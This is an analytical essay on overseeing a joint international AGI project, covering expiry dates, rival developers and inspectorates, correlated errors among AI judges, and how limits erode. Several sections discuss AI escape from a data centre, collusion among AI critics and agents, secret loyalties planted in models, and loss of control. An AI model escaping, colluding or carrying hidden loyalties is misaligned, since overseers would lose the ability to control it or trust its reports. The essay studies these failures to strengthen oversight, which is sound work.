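The members could avoid much of the problem by giving the two parts different defaults. If they missed the deadline, the project would lose its permission to start large training runs or release new models. Its duties to secure the weights, admit inspectors and respect other countries' sovereignty would continue, as would the limits on training elsewhere. Customers could keep using the models they already had, so a failed vote would not cut off hospitals that depended on them.

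This arrangement also has drawbacks. Countries outside the treaty could catch up during a long deadlock. The existing models might already be dangerous, and a pause in training would not stop the project from using them. The managers would also press the members for an extension as the date approached, perhaps warning that a rival was close behind. Members that could not check the warning might keep granting short extensions, as Congress did twice in 2026, until the deadline had little effect. Emergency exceptions to any kind of limit raise the same difficulty.

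The default is more likely to hold if nobody has to enforce it. Buterin's proposed chips, which stop unless three bodies sign every week, work like a sunset clause with a term of one week. A joint project could use longer terms. Its licence for large training runs would end on the renewal date, and its chips would stop accepting such runs until six founders signed a new licence. A host that wanted to continue without the founders would first have to break the chips' security.

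## Several rival bodies instead of one

An expiry date gives the founders of a joint project regular chances to refuse to renew it, and divided keys let them block individual actions. Neither helps them decide when to do so, because they are still much less capable than the project and get most of their information about it from the project itself. A rival with equally strong AI could find a flawed step in a safety case that the inspectors were unable to assess, and have a good reason to report it.

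Having rivals check a safety case helps the inspectors mainly when a fault is easier to confirm than to find. Suppose the safety case claims that a new model cannot copy itself out of its data centre, and a rival's AI spends a week finding a series of commands that lets it out. The inspectors would never have found those commands, but they can run them on an isolated copy and watch the result. Suppose instead that the rival disputes the twelfth step of a mathematical argument, and the project replies that the rival has misunderstood it. The inspectors cannot follow either expert's reasoning, so they might do little better than guess, like the judge in Engels and colleagues' debate game.

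Three arrangements could supply such a rival:

- Several organisations build comparable AI and compete with each other.
- One organisation runs several AI systems and sets some of them to find faults in the others' work.
- Two or more inspectorates, with separate staff and tools, review the same project.

### Rival developers

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare several competing developers with a single merged one. They find it very unclear which is better, but tentatively guess that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

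Rival laboratories employ the people best able to recognise malpractice and have an incentive to expose it. If only one project existed, few outsiders would have that skill, so an insider could more easily install a secret loyalty, where the AI covertly serves one person or group while seeming to serve everybody. A project without competitors would also have no commercial reason to sell its most advanced systems, so its inspectors would have to use weaker AI or a copy of the project's own. If there were several developers, inspectors could buy from a competitor.

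Hadshar and Davidson accept that designers could build checks into a single project, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. They expect such checks to be less robust than real competition, because the project's leaders can reverse a policy, while a company with competitors has to keep serving its customers to survive.

In a 2025 report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical functions from several independent providers. Suppose three companies each supply the AI for a third of an army's drones, and one has built a secret loyalty into its AI. The plotters control a third of the drones, and the rest still follow lawful orders. This protection works even if nobody detects the loyalty, so the purchasing rule is a structural limit. It fails if the companies share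 a weakness, for instance if they all build on the same underlying model.

### The cost in time

MacAskill's plan removes rivals so that the project has time to slow down. A project with a one-year lead can spend six months checking a model and still be ahead, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind during the same review. Developers that are close enough in ability to check each other are therefore under the most pressure to skip checking their own models.

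More developers also create more chances of an accident. If each of five developers independently had a 5% chance of building a system that nobody could control, the probability that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. Rivals can restrain a developer that tries to seize power, but they may be unable to contain an accident.

Hadshar and Davidson reply that governments could regulate the pace of competing companies, and that teams inside a single project might race each other anyway. They add that competition can also raise standards, because a company may examine its competitors' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or sell a safer product. But customers reward a safer product only if they can tell that it is safer, and with superhuman AI they may be no better than the inspectors at judging this.

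China would still be a competitor if Western projects merged. A merger would pool Western computing power, which might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and it would have a stronger motive to steal the model weights. Hadshar and Davidson add that governments that had merged the projects to beat China might find it harder to stop at the crucial moment. They conclude that the effect on the race with China could go either way.

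A note in Forethought's series on international projects offers a compromise. It argues that such a project should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Outside companies could then build AI for auditing and sell it to the inspectors. The note concedes that it is uncertain whether anyone can separate these abilities. Auditing is a hard case, because an AI that can find the flaw in a plan for a new training run probably understands AI research well enough to plan one.

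### Many owners of one company

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, places some of the rivalry among the developer's owners. One or more companies would build AGI under rules set by the host government, and investors worldwide could buy shares. In the single-company version, governments would help the company gain a large lead, for example by subsidising it and restricting its competitors' access to chips, and the company could also buy those competitors.

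Rival powers could buy in as well, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Anyone could share in the profits, but only citizens of countries that accepted common rules on AI could hold the shares with more votes. Some of the data centres would be abroad to make it harder for the host country to seize the company. Bostrom hopes that influential people in many countries would defend the company's property rights because they had invested in it. He also expects established property law to be more reliable than institutions that governments invent specially for AGI.

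Bostrom takes no side between one company and several, but he writes that competition gives each company less influence over how AGI affects the world, because if one declines to build a harmful product, another may build it and take the profits. He treats this as a reason for anyone who wants the leading developer to have such influence to favour a single company, or very few. Competition would also lower profits, leaving customers with more of the gains.

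Bostrom's plan for wide ownership does little to help an outmatched overseer. A pension fund in Oslo can see the share price and the dividend, but it knows no more than the inspectors about whether a safety case is sound, and it may prefer faster growth. Bostrom leaves the safety rules mainly to the host government, which would still face the capability gap. Wide ownership is more useful against government seizure, because the government would be taking the property of its allies, its rivals and many of its own citizens.

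### States that can sabotage each other

Superintelligence Strategy, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence between states. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals can sabotage the attempt. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each state knows this, so it holds back. The three call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

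Deterrence requires less of an overseer than a safety review does. A rival state only has to notice that the project is about to pull far ahead, without understanding its AI. This is still much harder than noticing a missile launch. Satellites can detect new data centres but not better algorithms, so the rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If AI research sped up sharply, the decisive advance could also come before a government had finished debating its response.

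The threat has to be believable too. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, and if a government waits for proof, the project may already be able to defend itself. Sabotage may also delay the project only briefly, because a fast-growing project could replace half its chips within months.

A joint project with data centres in several countries would be harder to deter than a national one, because an attack on it would be an attack on all its members. The members would also have less reason to fear each other's separate programmes, which is one reason to join.

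### Rival AI systems inside one project

A project could set its own AI systems against each other without any race between companies, because its members would still control the pace. In AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler disputes the assumption that all highly capable AI systems will side with each other against people. He argues that collusion succeeds only under certain conditions, and that designers can create the opposite ones.

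| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| It works even if some refuse to join | One defector ruins it |
| Similar training and aims | Different training and opposed aims |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels |
| Repeated dealings in which each can see what the others did | Single decisions that the others cannot observe |
| Everyone knows the situation | Each knows only its own task |

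Under Drexler's scheme, some AI systems would compete to propose plans and others to criticise them. People would choose between the plans, specialised systems would carry out the chosen one in small steps, and separate systems would monitor the work. For the joint project's training run, the members might give the safety case to five critics that could not communicate with each other, and reward each critic for every fault it reported that the inspectors confirmed. A deception would survive only if none of the five reported it. Drexler concludes that people can get reliable answers from superhuman systems they do not trust individually.

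The conclusion depends on developers keeping the systems apart, which they have not always managed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to run them separately. In tests described in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), four frontier models accepted offers to collude. Systems with nearly identical training might even collude without communicating, since each could predict what the others would probably do.

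*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies to AI some of the methods long used to prevent collusion between human officials. The team that trains the agents should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion, and developers should regularly change which model versions work together. In a joint project, this would mean that the managers who build the main AI do not choose its critics, and each member government could choose one.

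### What independence is worth

Critics that never collude can still overlook the same problem. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a standard way to estimate its effect is the beta factor method. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, the analyst assigns a share β of each component's failures to causes that disable all the components together, and treats the rest as independent. If each of n checkers misses a problem with probability p, the chance that all of them miss it is roughly

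βp + ((1 − β)p)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose three checkers each miss 30% of problems. If their misses are independent, 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7%, of problems get past all three. If half of each checker's misses come from a cause common to all three, the figure is 0.15 + 0.15<sup>3</sup>, or about 15%.

| Number of checkers | All miss it (independent) | All miss it (a tenth of misses shared) | All miss it (half shared) |
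|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 3% | 15% |

If checkers share half their misses, going from three checkers to ten achieves almost nothing. Reducing the shared proportion from a half to a tenth makes three checkers three times as effective. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, reports that common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures in engineered systems, and that adding identical units beyond the first two or three usually improves reliability little. He recommends using components from different manufacturers that rely on different technologies, and advises against shared power, control or location.

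### Whether AI models miss the same things

An inspectorate that took this advice would buy its AI from a different company. Evidence suggests that this helps less than one might hope and may help less as models improve.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap after allowing for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if they had nothing in common. If they in fact match on 91%, the simplest version of the measure is

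(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5,

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and takes account of how confident each model was. The researchers sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The abler the models, the more alike their mistakes were.

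The researchers also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a much smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. An inspectorate's AI might likewise be too lenient towards a project's AI that resembles it.

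Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and designs differed.

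Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. One wrong option may be especially tempting, and if the answer key is mistaken, all the best models will seem to make the same error. Goel and colleagues also point out that their results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it less able.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

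n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4,

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The figure describes how much statistical evidence the votes contain and does not predict how accurate the vote will be. In this case the majority was right 93.3% of the time, little better than the models' own average.

Human judgement may be less uniform than AI judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But estimates for AI vary with the method. When *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on 41 questions, the correlation was 0.43 under one way of grading and 0.21 under another.

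#### Using imperfect rivals

Taking a majority vote wastes much of what different models know. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models answer legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The models that were wrong had mostly made the same mistake and outvoted the others.

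Adding judges can make a wrong verdict more likely. If a certain kind of safety case misleads each judge 60% of the time, a majority of three independent judges will be wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that extra AI judges can make a system more likely to accept a wrong answer if the judges share blind spots.

Inspectors would do better to follow up every objection than to count votes. One critic with a working demonstration of a fault should outweigh nine that found nothing. Following up objections works for faults that the inspectors can confirm, but it takes time because most objections raised by a single critic will be mistaken. The project would also have reason to flood the inspectors with trivial objections.

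A second model adds some new findings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two reviewers' findings overlapped by 52% when both were the same model and by 37 to 46% when the models differed. Weaker models may add more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, although a vote among only the three strongest models was still more accurate on the same 400 pairs. An inspectorate could therefore keep some older and simpler systems as extra critics. Their objections would be poor on average, but they might catch a mistake that all the strongest models make.

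### Rival overseers

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended giving two agencies the same job, which governments often treat as waste. His article opens with a pilot who landed an airliner safely despite a faulty rudder because other parts of the aircraft could make up for it. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's warning that if an organisation had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts," nobody could detect its errors.

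A joint project might have two inspectorates, one that the United States appoints and one that the other eight founders appoint. Unlike a single inspectorate, the two could disagree about a training run, which would alert the founders that something needed explaining, even if they could not tell which inspectorate was right.

The founders would have to require both inspectorates to approve. If either approval were enough, the project would go to the more lenient one, and the inspectorates might compete to be lenient. The American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its federal regulator in 2007, shortly before the housing crash, and critics said it was looking for gentler treatment. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, faults earlier theories of duplication for taking agencies' behaviour as given. In his model, agencies choose how hard to work, and their goals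 may differ from those of the politicians who created them.

#### When more guards make a site less safe

In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. The abstract of his article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, calls extra guards the most tempting response to the September 2001 attacks. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons.

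Several bodies can all fail from the same cause, which is known as common-cause failure. The three hydraulic lines on a DC-10 airliner were meant to back each other up, but an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all of them. People can create the same weakness. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* recounts that officials posted extra security staff at the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's home after death threats in 1984, but left in place bodyguards whose community her crackdown had enraged. Two of her bodyguards killed her that October.

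Another problem with using several bodies is shirking. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because its switches were upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the crash, since each could rely on the others. The crews at Minot who loaded nuclear warheads by mistake had also trusted one another's checks.

The last is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because the system seems safer. The managers of a joint project might propose bolder training runs if they expected two inspectorates to catch any mistake. Norman's own reason is that dedicated workers get round safety measures that slow their work, for example by propping open a locked door.

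Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that the result depends on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn changes only the reduction, making it 15% of the current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

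| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the site is defenceless with six guards. Under Bunn's, it is safest with about five, and ten are still better than one. If each guard reduced the others' effectiveness by only 5%, protection would rise to almost 100% and stay there until the force was very large. Bunn argues that his assumption is more plausible because sites around the world use many guards, and the people who run them evidently do not expect protection to collapse. He also notes that a larger force can post guards in pairs, so that one traitor does less damage. But he had no public data to show which assumption was right.

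Bunn proposes measuring the effect in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. The founders of a joint project could run a similar experiment with safety cases that contain known faults. They would send some cases to one inspectorate and some to two, without telling either whether the other was reviewing the same case, and compare how many faults the inspectors found. If two inspectorates found hardly more than one, the founders would know that they were paying for a second review that added little.

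## What keeps a limit in force against a stronger party

The project can start a training run even if two inspectorates refuse it, and every structural limit has this weakness. A project that can outwit its inspectors on safety may also be able to evade a count of its chips, persuade its members to change the limit, or ignore the limit altogether. If so, limits fail later than review but for the same reason, which is that the project outmatches its overseers.

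### Parchment barriers

The objection is much older than AI. In 1788 James Madison, one of the main designers of the United States Constitution, argued in Federalist No. 48 (reproduced by the American Presidency Project) that it was not enough to write down the boundaries between the branches of government and "trust to these parchment barriers". He told Thomas Jefferson that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated such barriers, and that a bill of rights failed just when people most needed it.

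Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why powerful people obey constitutions. A popular president and most voters might believe that the country must fight a war the constitution forbids. The usual answer, that the courts would stop him, doesn't explain why presidents obey judges, who have no soldiers.

Madison's solution was to give power to people who would have their own reasons to defend the limits. Levinson argues that this works only if those people gain from keeping to the rules and the arrangement that gives them power is itself hard to overturn. Madison did not explain how either condition would be met. He hoped, for example, that Congress and the president would guard their powers against each other, but Levinson points out that politicians succeed by getting policies adopted, which often means cooperating. A founding government's representative in a joint project might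 likewise care more about her country's access to the models than about preserving its right to refuse.

Levinson also collects reasons why powerful people keep to arrangements that do not suit them:

- **Coordination.** People who disagree about nearly everything may still want an agreed way to settle disputes. The losers of an election may accept the result because the alternative could be civil war.
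- **Reputation.** A government that breaks agreements whenever it likes will find it harder to make new ones.
- **Investment.** Political parties and interest groups build themselves around the existing rules, and would have to start again if the rules changed.
- **Political feedback.** Some rules create their own supporters. American tax relief on mortgage interest has homeowners and lenders to defend it.

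Most of these reasons weaken when one side expects to become much stronger. Suppose the country hosting the project would gain 10 units at once by breaking the treaty, then lose 2 units a year because the other members stopped cooperating. If it expects to need their cooperation for ten years, it would lose 20 units in total, so it complies. If it expects AI to replace the other members' chips and markets within three years, it would lose only 6, so it gains by breaking the treaty. Coordination also weakens, because a side that expects to win a conflict has less reason to avoid one.

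In *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, the law professor Josh Chafetz replies that Levinson leaves out morality. People may obey a constitution because they feel obliged to accept what their community has decided is good for it. That sense of obligation doesn't necessarily fade as a country grows stronger, but treaty drafters can't count on every future leader having it.

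### Relabelling

A party can get round a limit by moving the forbidden activity somewhere the wording does not cover. The governments that adopted the euro agreed to limit their annual budget deficits to 3% of GDP. Suppose one of them borrows 4% of GDP. It records 3% as its deficit and puts the other 1% into the state railway, calling this a purchase of shares, which does not count towards the deficit. Its debt rises by 4% of GDP, but on paper it has kept to the limit.

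The difference between the rise in debt and the recorded deficit is called a stock-flow adjustment. Many have legitimate causes, such as a government saving a surplus in a pension fund instead of paying off its debt. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, looked for signs that governments in 15 EU countries used these adjustments to hide borrowing between 1980 and 2003. If governments were hiding nothing, the size of the adjustments should not depend on the size of the deficits. Up to 1997 the correlation was −0.03, effectively zero. From 1998, when the EU's Stability and Growth Pact made the deficit limit binding, it was −0.53, meaning that governments that borrowed more outside the deficit tended to record smaller deficits.

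In the main estimate, each extra percentage point of GDP borrowed outside the deficit after 1997 went with a recorded deficit 0.25 points lower. For governments whose debt was on course to grow by more than 3% of GDP, the figure was 0.62, though it is imprecise. The pattern was also strongest for the part of the deficit that recessions cause, when the limit is hardest to keep. Governments therefore seem to have relabelled borrowing mainly when the rule constrained them.

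Some governments also influenced the definitions. In 1995 Germany took over 204 billion marks of debt from the agency that had held East Germany's state companies. The German statistical office wanted to count this towards the deficit, but the finance minister, Theo Waigel, objected, and the EU's statistical office sided with him.

Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026) cast doubt on other evidence of this kind in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*. They show that some common ways of calculating the adjustment accidentally include part of the deficit, which creates a correlation even if governments hide nothing. When they recalculated the figures for all 27 members from 1995 to 2024, the correlation with the budget balance shrank from −0.77 to −0.13. Their criticism applies mainly to calculations that leave out interest payments. Von Hagen and Wolff used the full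 deficit, and an arithmetic error would not explain why their correlation appeared only once the limit was binding. Even so, a single study covering six years under the rule is modest evidence.

Governments sometimes report false figures. Alves and colleagues recount that Greece's 2009 deficit was reported as 3.7% of GDP in April of that year, and that statisticians had corrected it to 15.4% by November 2010.

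The limit still seems to have had some effect. In one of von Hagen and Wolff's estimates, which allows for the adjustments, governments' debt grew almost three percentage points of GDP a year more slowly after 1997. Other things also changed in those years, so the rule may not explain all of the difference.

A joint project with a ceiling on training compute could relabel in the same way, for instance by splitting a large run into stages and calling the later ones "evaluation". Finance ministries did this with only human accountants. Von Hagen and Wolff detected the relabelling by comparing the deficit with total debt, which is harder to hide. The inspectors could similarly compare the training the project reports with the total electricity its data centres use. They would not learn what the extra computation was for, but they would know how much the project had to explain, and they should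 be most suspicious when it reports a total just below the ceiling.

### Amendment by the bound party

A party that can rewrite its own limit does not need to evade it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

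The usual objection to pausing alone is a reasonable argument for the change, but the competition was foreseeable. A pledge to pause matters mainly when pausing would be a serious disadvantage, as it is in a close race. Madison complained that bills of rights fail when they are most needed, and this promise also gave way in the kind of situation it was made for.

Anthropic made the promise to itself, so no outsider had the right to block the amendment. Thomas Hobbes made the same point about kings in 1651, when he wrote that someone bound only to himself is not bound. MacAskill's draft treaty for a joint project is somewhat stronger, because members holding two thirds of the votes must approve the project's responsible scaling policy. But the United States might hold two thirds of the votes under that draft, and it could then approve changes to the policy alone, as Anthropic could.

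Publishing the policy did have some effect, because everyone could see what the company had removed. Without a written pledge, outsiders would have had nothing to compare the company's conduct with.

### Formal power without real power

In November 2023, OpenAI's parent was a non-profit organisation whose board already had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

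A law firm that later reviewed these events found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Whether or not the board was right, the case shows how weak its authority was on its own. The company needed its staff and Microsoft's money and computing power, and the board controlled none of them. The directors also gave the public almost no explanation, so outsiders had little reason to take their side.

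The board's position failed Levinson's condition of being hard to overturn. The founders of a joint project can test their own arrangements by asking what the project would lose the day after it defied their order. It would lose something at once if they supply its chips, electricity or part of the key to the model weights, but it may lose nothing if they can only pass a resolution.

### Emergencies and growing mandates

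Limits can also give way through a series of steps that each look sensible. Rost's paper on the limits of governance describes three ways in which the mandate of a very capable AI might grow:

- **Voluntary delegation.** Parliaments see that the AI does its first job well, and lawfully hand it another, and then another.
- **Crisis response.** A pandemic or a financial collapse leads the AI to act beyond its mandate. If the action works, politicians are likely to approve it afterwards.
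- **Unclear boundaries.** Problems overlap, so an AI that can see connections between them always has a reason to extend its work in the name of coordination.

For these, Rost suggests constitutional rules that are hard to change, emergency plans agreed in advance, and an independent body to decide where the mandate ends. He expects all three pressures to operate at once. A requirement that the AI take over only what people cannot do well would not help much, because a superhuman system would meet it almost everywhere.

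In the European Union, the European Commission must reconsider a draft law if national parliaments holding a third of the allotted votes object that it belongs at national level. Objections first reached this threshold in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of support among governments, but did not accept that it had overstepped its powers. Rost points out that the Commission could have kept the proposal. The parliaments argued mostly about whether the law was a good idea, which suggests that people find it hard to separate questions about powers from questions about policy.

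Emergency powers can outlast the emergency, but outsiders can stop this, as a court did in Germany. Since 2009 the German constitution has had a "debt brake", which limits the federal government's borrowing to 0.35% of GDP a year, adjusted for the business cycle. Parliament can suspend the brake in an emergency, and did so during the pandemic. The government then moved permission to borrow an unused 60 billion euros into a fund for climate projects. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared this void, because the government had not shown how the spending related to the emergency. The government lost the money and had to rewrite its budget.

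The court required the government to justify the link, so it did not have to decide whether the climate projects were worthwhile. Judges could require the same of a joint project, though a superhuman AI would be very good at producing plausible links.

### When loosening a limit is good sense

Some limits should change. In March 2025 Germany amended its debt brake. Defence and related spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the limit, the sixteen states may borrow a little, and a separate fund may borrow 500 billion euros for infrastructure over twelve years.

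A critic could call this a clear failure. Friedrich Merz, soon to be chancellor, had campaigned to keep the debt brake, and his party had brought the court case over the 60 billion euros. A constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds majority, which would have been much harder to reach in the newly elected parliament, so the outgoing parliament met after the election and passed the change. The exemption for defence has no upper limit and also covers intelligence services, civil protection and aid to countries under attack, so governments now have a reason to call more of their spending defence.

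There is also a good case for changing the rule. Russia was at war in Ukraine, and the United States had become a less certain ally. Anyone who read a newspaper could judge those reasons without relying on the finance ministry. The government also changed the rule openly, through the constitutional procedure, when it could have tried more creative accounting. A rule that prevented a country from paying for its defence would have been a bad one. If the new rule proves too loose, a later parliament can tighten it, though with more debt to pay off.

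The comparison suggests how to tell a sensible change to an AI treaty from a failure of its limits. Members should be wary of a change if the reasons for it come mostly from the project, if the project or its host could pass it with little outside support, or if nobody could undo its consequences. By these criteria, the only problem with the German amendment was how its supporters assembled the majority. A request to raise a compute ceiling because a rival was secretly catching up could raise all three concerns.

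The members could also write into the treaty that relaxing a limit takes more votes than tightening it, and that any relaxation must wait a year before it takes effect. The United States Constitution delays changes to the pay of members of Congress until after the next election, so that they cannot vote themselves an immediate rise. A delay gives outsiders time to check the reasons for relaxing a limit, and if the danger cited is real, it will usually still be there a year later. But if a rival really were only a few months behind, the delay would be harmful, and the members would feel the same pressure as Anthropic did.

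### Limits that outsiders hold from early on

The first reply to the enforcement objection is that if members set the limits before the project becomes stronger than they are, and people outside the project hold the means of enforcement, the limits will not depend on the project's later consent.

The enforcer's independence from the party a limit binds may matter more than the limit's wording. Von Hagen and Wolff cite a 1996 study of 47 American states by Bohn and Inman, which found that balanced-budget requirements significantly increased a state's surplus only if they were in the constitution and enforced by a supreme court with elected judges. Where politicians appointed the judges, the requirements had no significant effect.

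However, independence is not enough if the overseers have nothing the stronger party needs. Levinson describes how the Federalist party, after losing the election of 1800, tried to keep its influence through judges it had appointed. Jefferson's party repealed the law that had created their new posts, began impeaching Federalist judges, and intimidated the Supreme Court into compliance. The founders that supply a joint project with chips are in a stronger position than those judges because the project needs the chips, at least until it can make its own.

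Limits are also easier to agree on early. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that even very powerful leaders have good reason to want protections while none of them knows who will end up ahead, and that if they reach an agreement at that stage, they can hold each other to it. The report accepts that a powerful leader might later remove many of the safeguards, but argues that some of them can't be removed by one leader alone. It adds that leaders may not consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity, which safeguards can prevent.

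Outsiders can hold a stronger party to a limit by withholding something it needs, but only while they still have something to withhold and are willing to withhold it. Withholding is easier when they only have to do nothing, as with chips that need regular permission to run.

### Rules built into the AI workforce

People inside an organisation have always helped to keep limits on it in force. A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, clerks who will process the arrests and engineers who will keep the electricity on, and any of them may refuse. OpenAI's staff were able to overrule their board in 2023 because the company could not run without them. Forethought points out that AI would remove this restraint if it did the work and obeyed one person, who would then no longer have to persuade anybody.

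This could happen without a plot. In one of the report's scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical orders, but the managers argue that this would slow the work down, so the company trains it to follow any legal order. Later it follows orders that could help someone seize power, such as giving the next generation of AI a secret loyalty. In another scenario, the military trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority.

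The report recommends building into AI systems the restraint that human workers used to provide. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to assist with coups. Those that do AI research should also refuse to help anyone get around security measures or insert secret loyalties. Independent teams should try to make the systems break these rules, and auditors should examine the models, training data and code. Security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from using a copy without the rules.

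In a joint project, relying on the AI itself to refuse improper orders has an unusual advantage over other limits. If a manager orders the AI to disable the monitoring in a data centre, the most capable system available is the one judging whether the order is proper. It would understand a disguised request that a human inspector would miss.

Its weakness is that whoever trains the AI to follow the rules can also train it not to. Forethought acknowledges that auditors may find secret loyalties very hard to detect, especially if the project is far ahead of them technically. A leader who corrupted one generation of the AI could use it to corrupt the next. The founders would therefore have to control the training process, not just approve a document about how the AI should behave.

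"Follow the law" is also an imprecise instruction. A project of nine governments would be subject to nine legal systems, and a leader who controls a parliament can change one of them. The AI would need a few prohibitions that hold even if the law changes. These would have to be chosen carefully, because an AI that refused too much could block lawful orders in a real emergency.

These rules restrain people who want to misuse AI, but they do nothing if the AI itself does not accept them. Rost examines whether a superhuman system could be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown even though it could resist. The system might truly value being correctable, but ensuring that is the unsolved alignment problem. It might be technically unable to escape, but nobody has demonstrated this for a system so capable. Or it might be too weak to escape, in which case it is not the system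 people are worried about. Rost leaves open that such an AI might decide for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile, though the founders could not enforce this.

### The case for not building it

Aguirre and the MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher conclude that people should not build such a system, at least for now. Aguirre argues that nobody can control something they can neither understand nor predict, and that AI far more capable than people would take power from its owners instead of giving it to them. Barnett and Scher write that AI researchers understand little about how their systems work and have no robust way to steer them. They regard losing control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon. On this view, whether the treaty lets the project build superhuman AI at all matters much more than its other limits.

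Aguirre wants to prevent only AI systems that act independently, work across nearly all subjects and match or exceed the best human experts, all at once. He would still allow a program that was brilliant at designing drugs but could do nothing else. Besides caps on compute, he proposes strict liability for developers of systems with all three properties, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get protection from this liability. A company that found a way round the cap would then still face a financial risk for building such a system.

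A ban is also a limit, and can fail in all the ways described above. A developer could relabel a general system as a collection of narrow tools. Governments could amend the ban under pressure from industry, or suspend it when a rival seemed to be cheating, and the body in charge might have no real power over a large state. Aguirre himself expects governments to act only once people widely understand what is being built.

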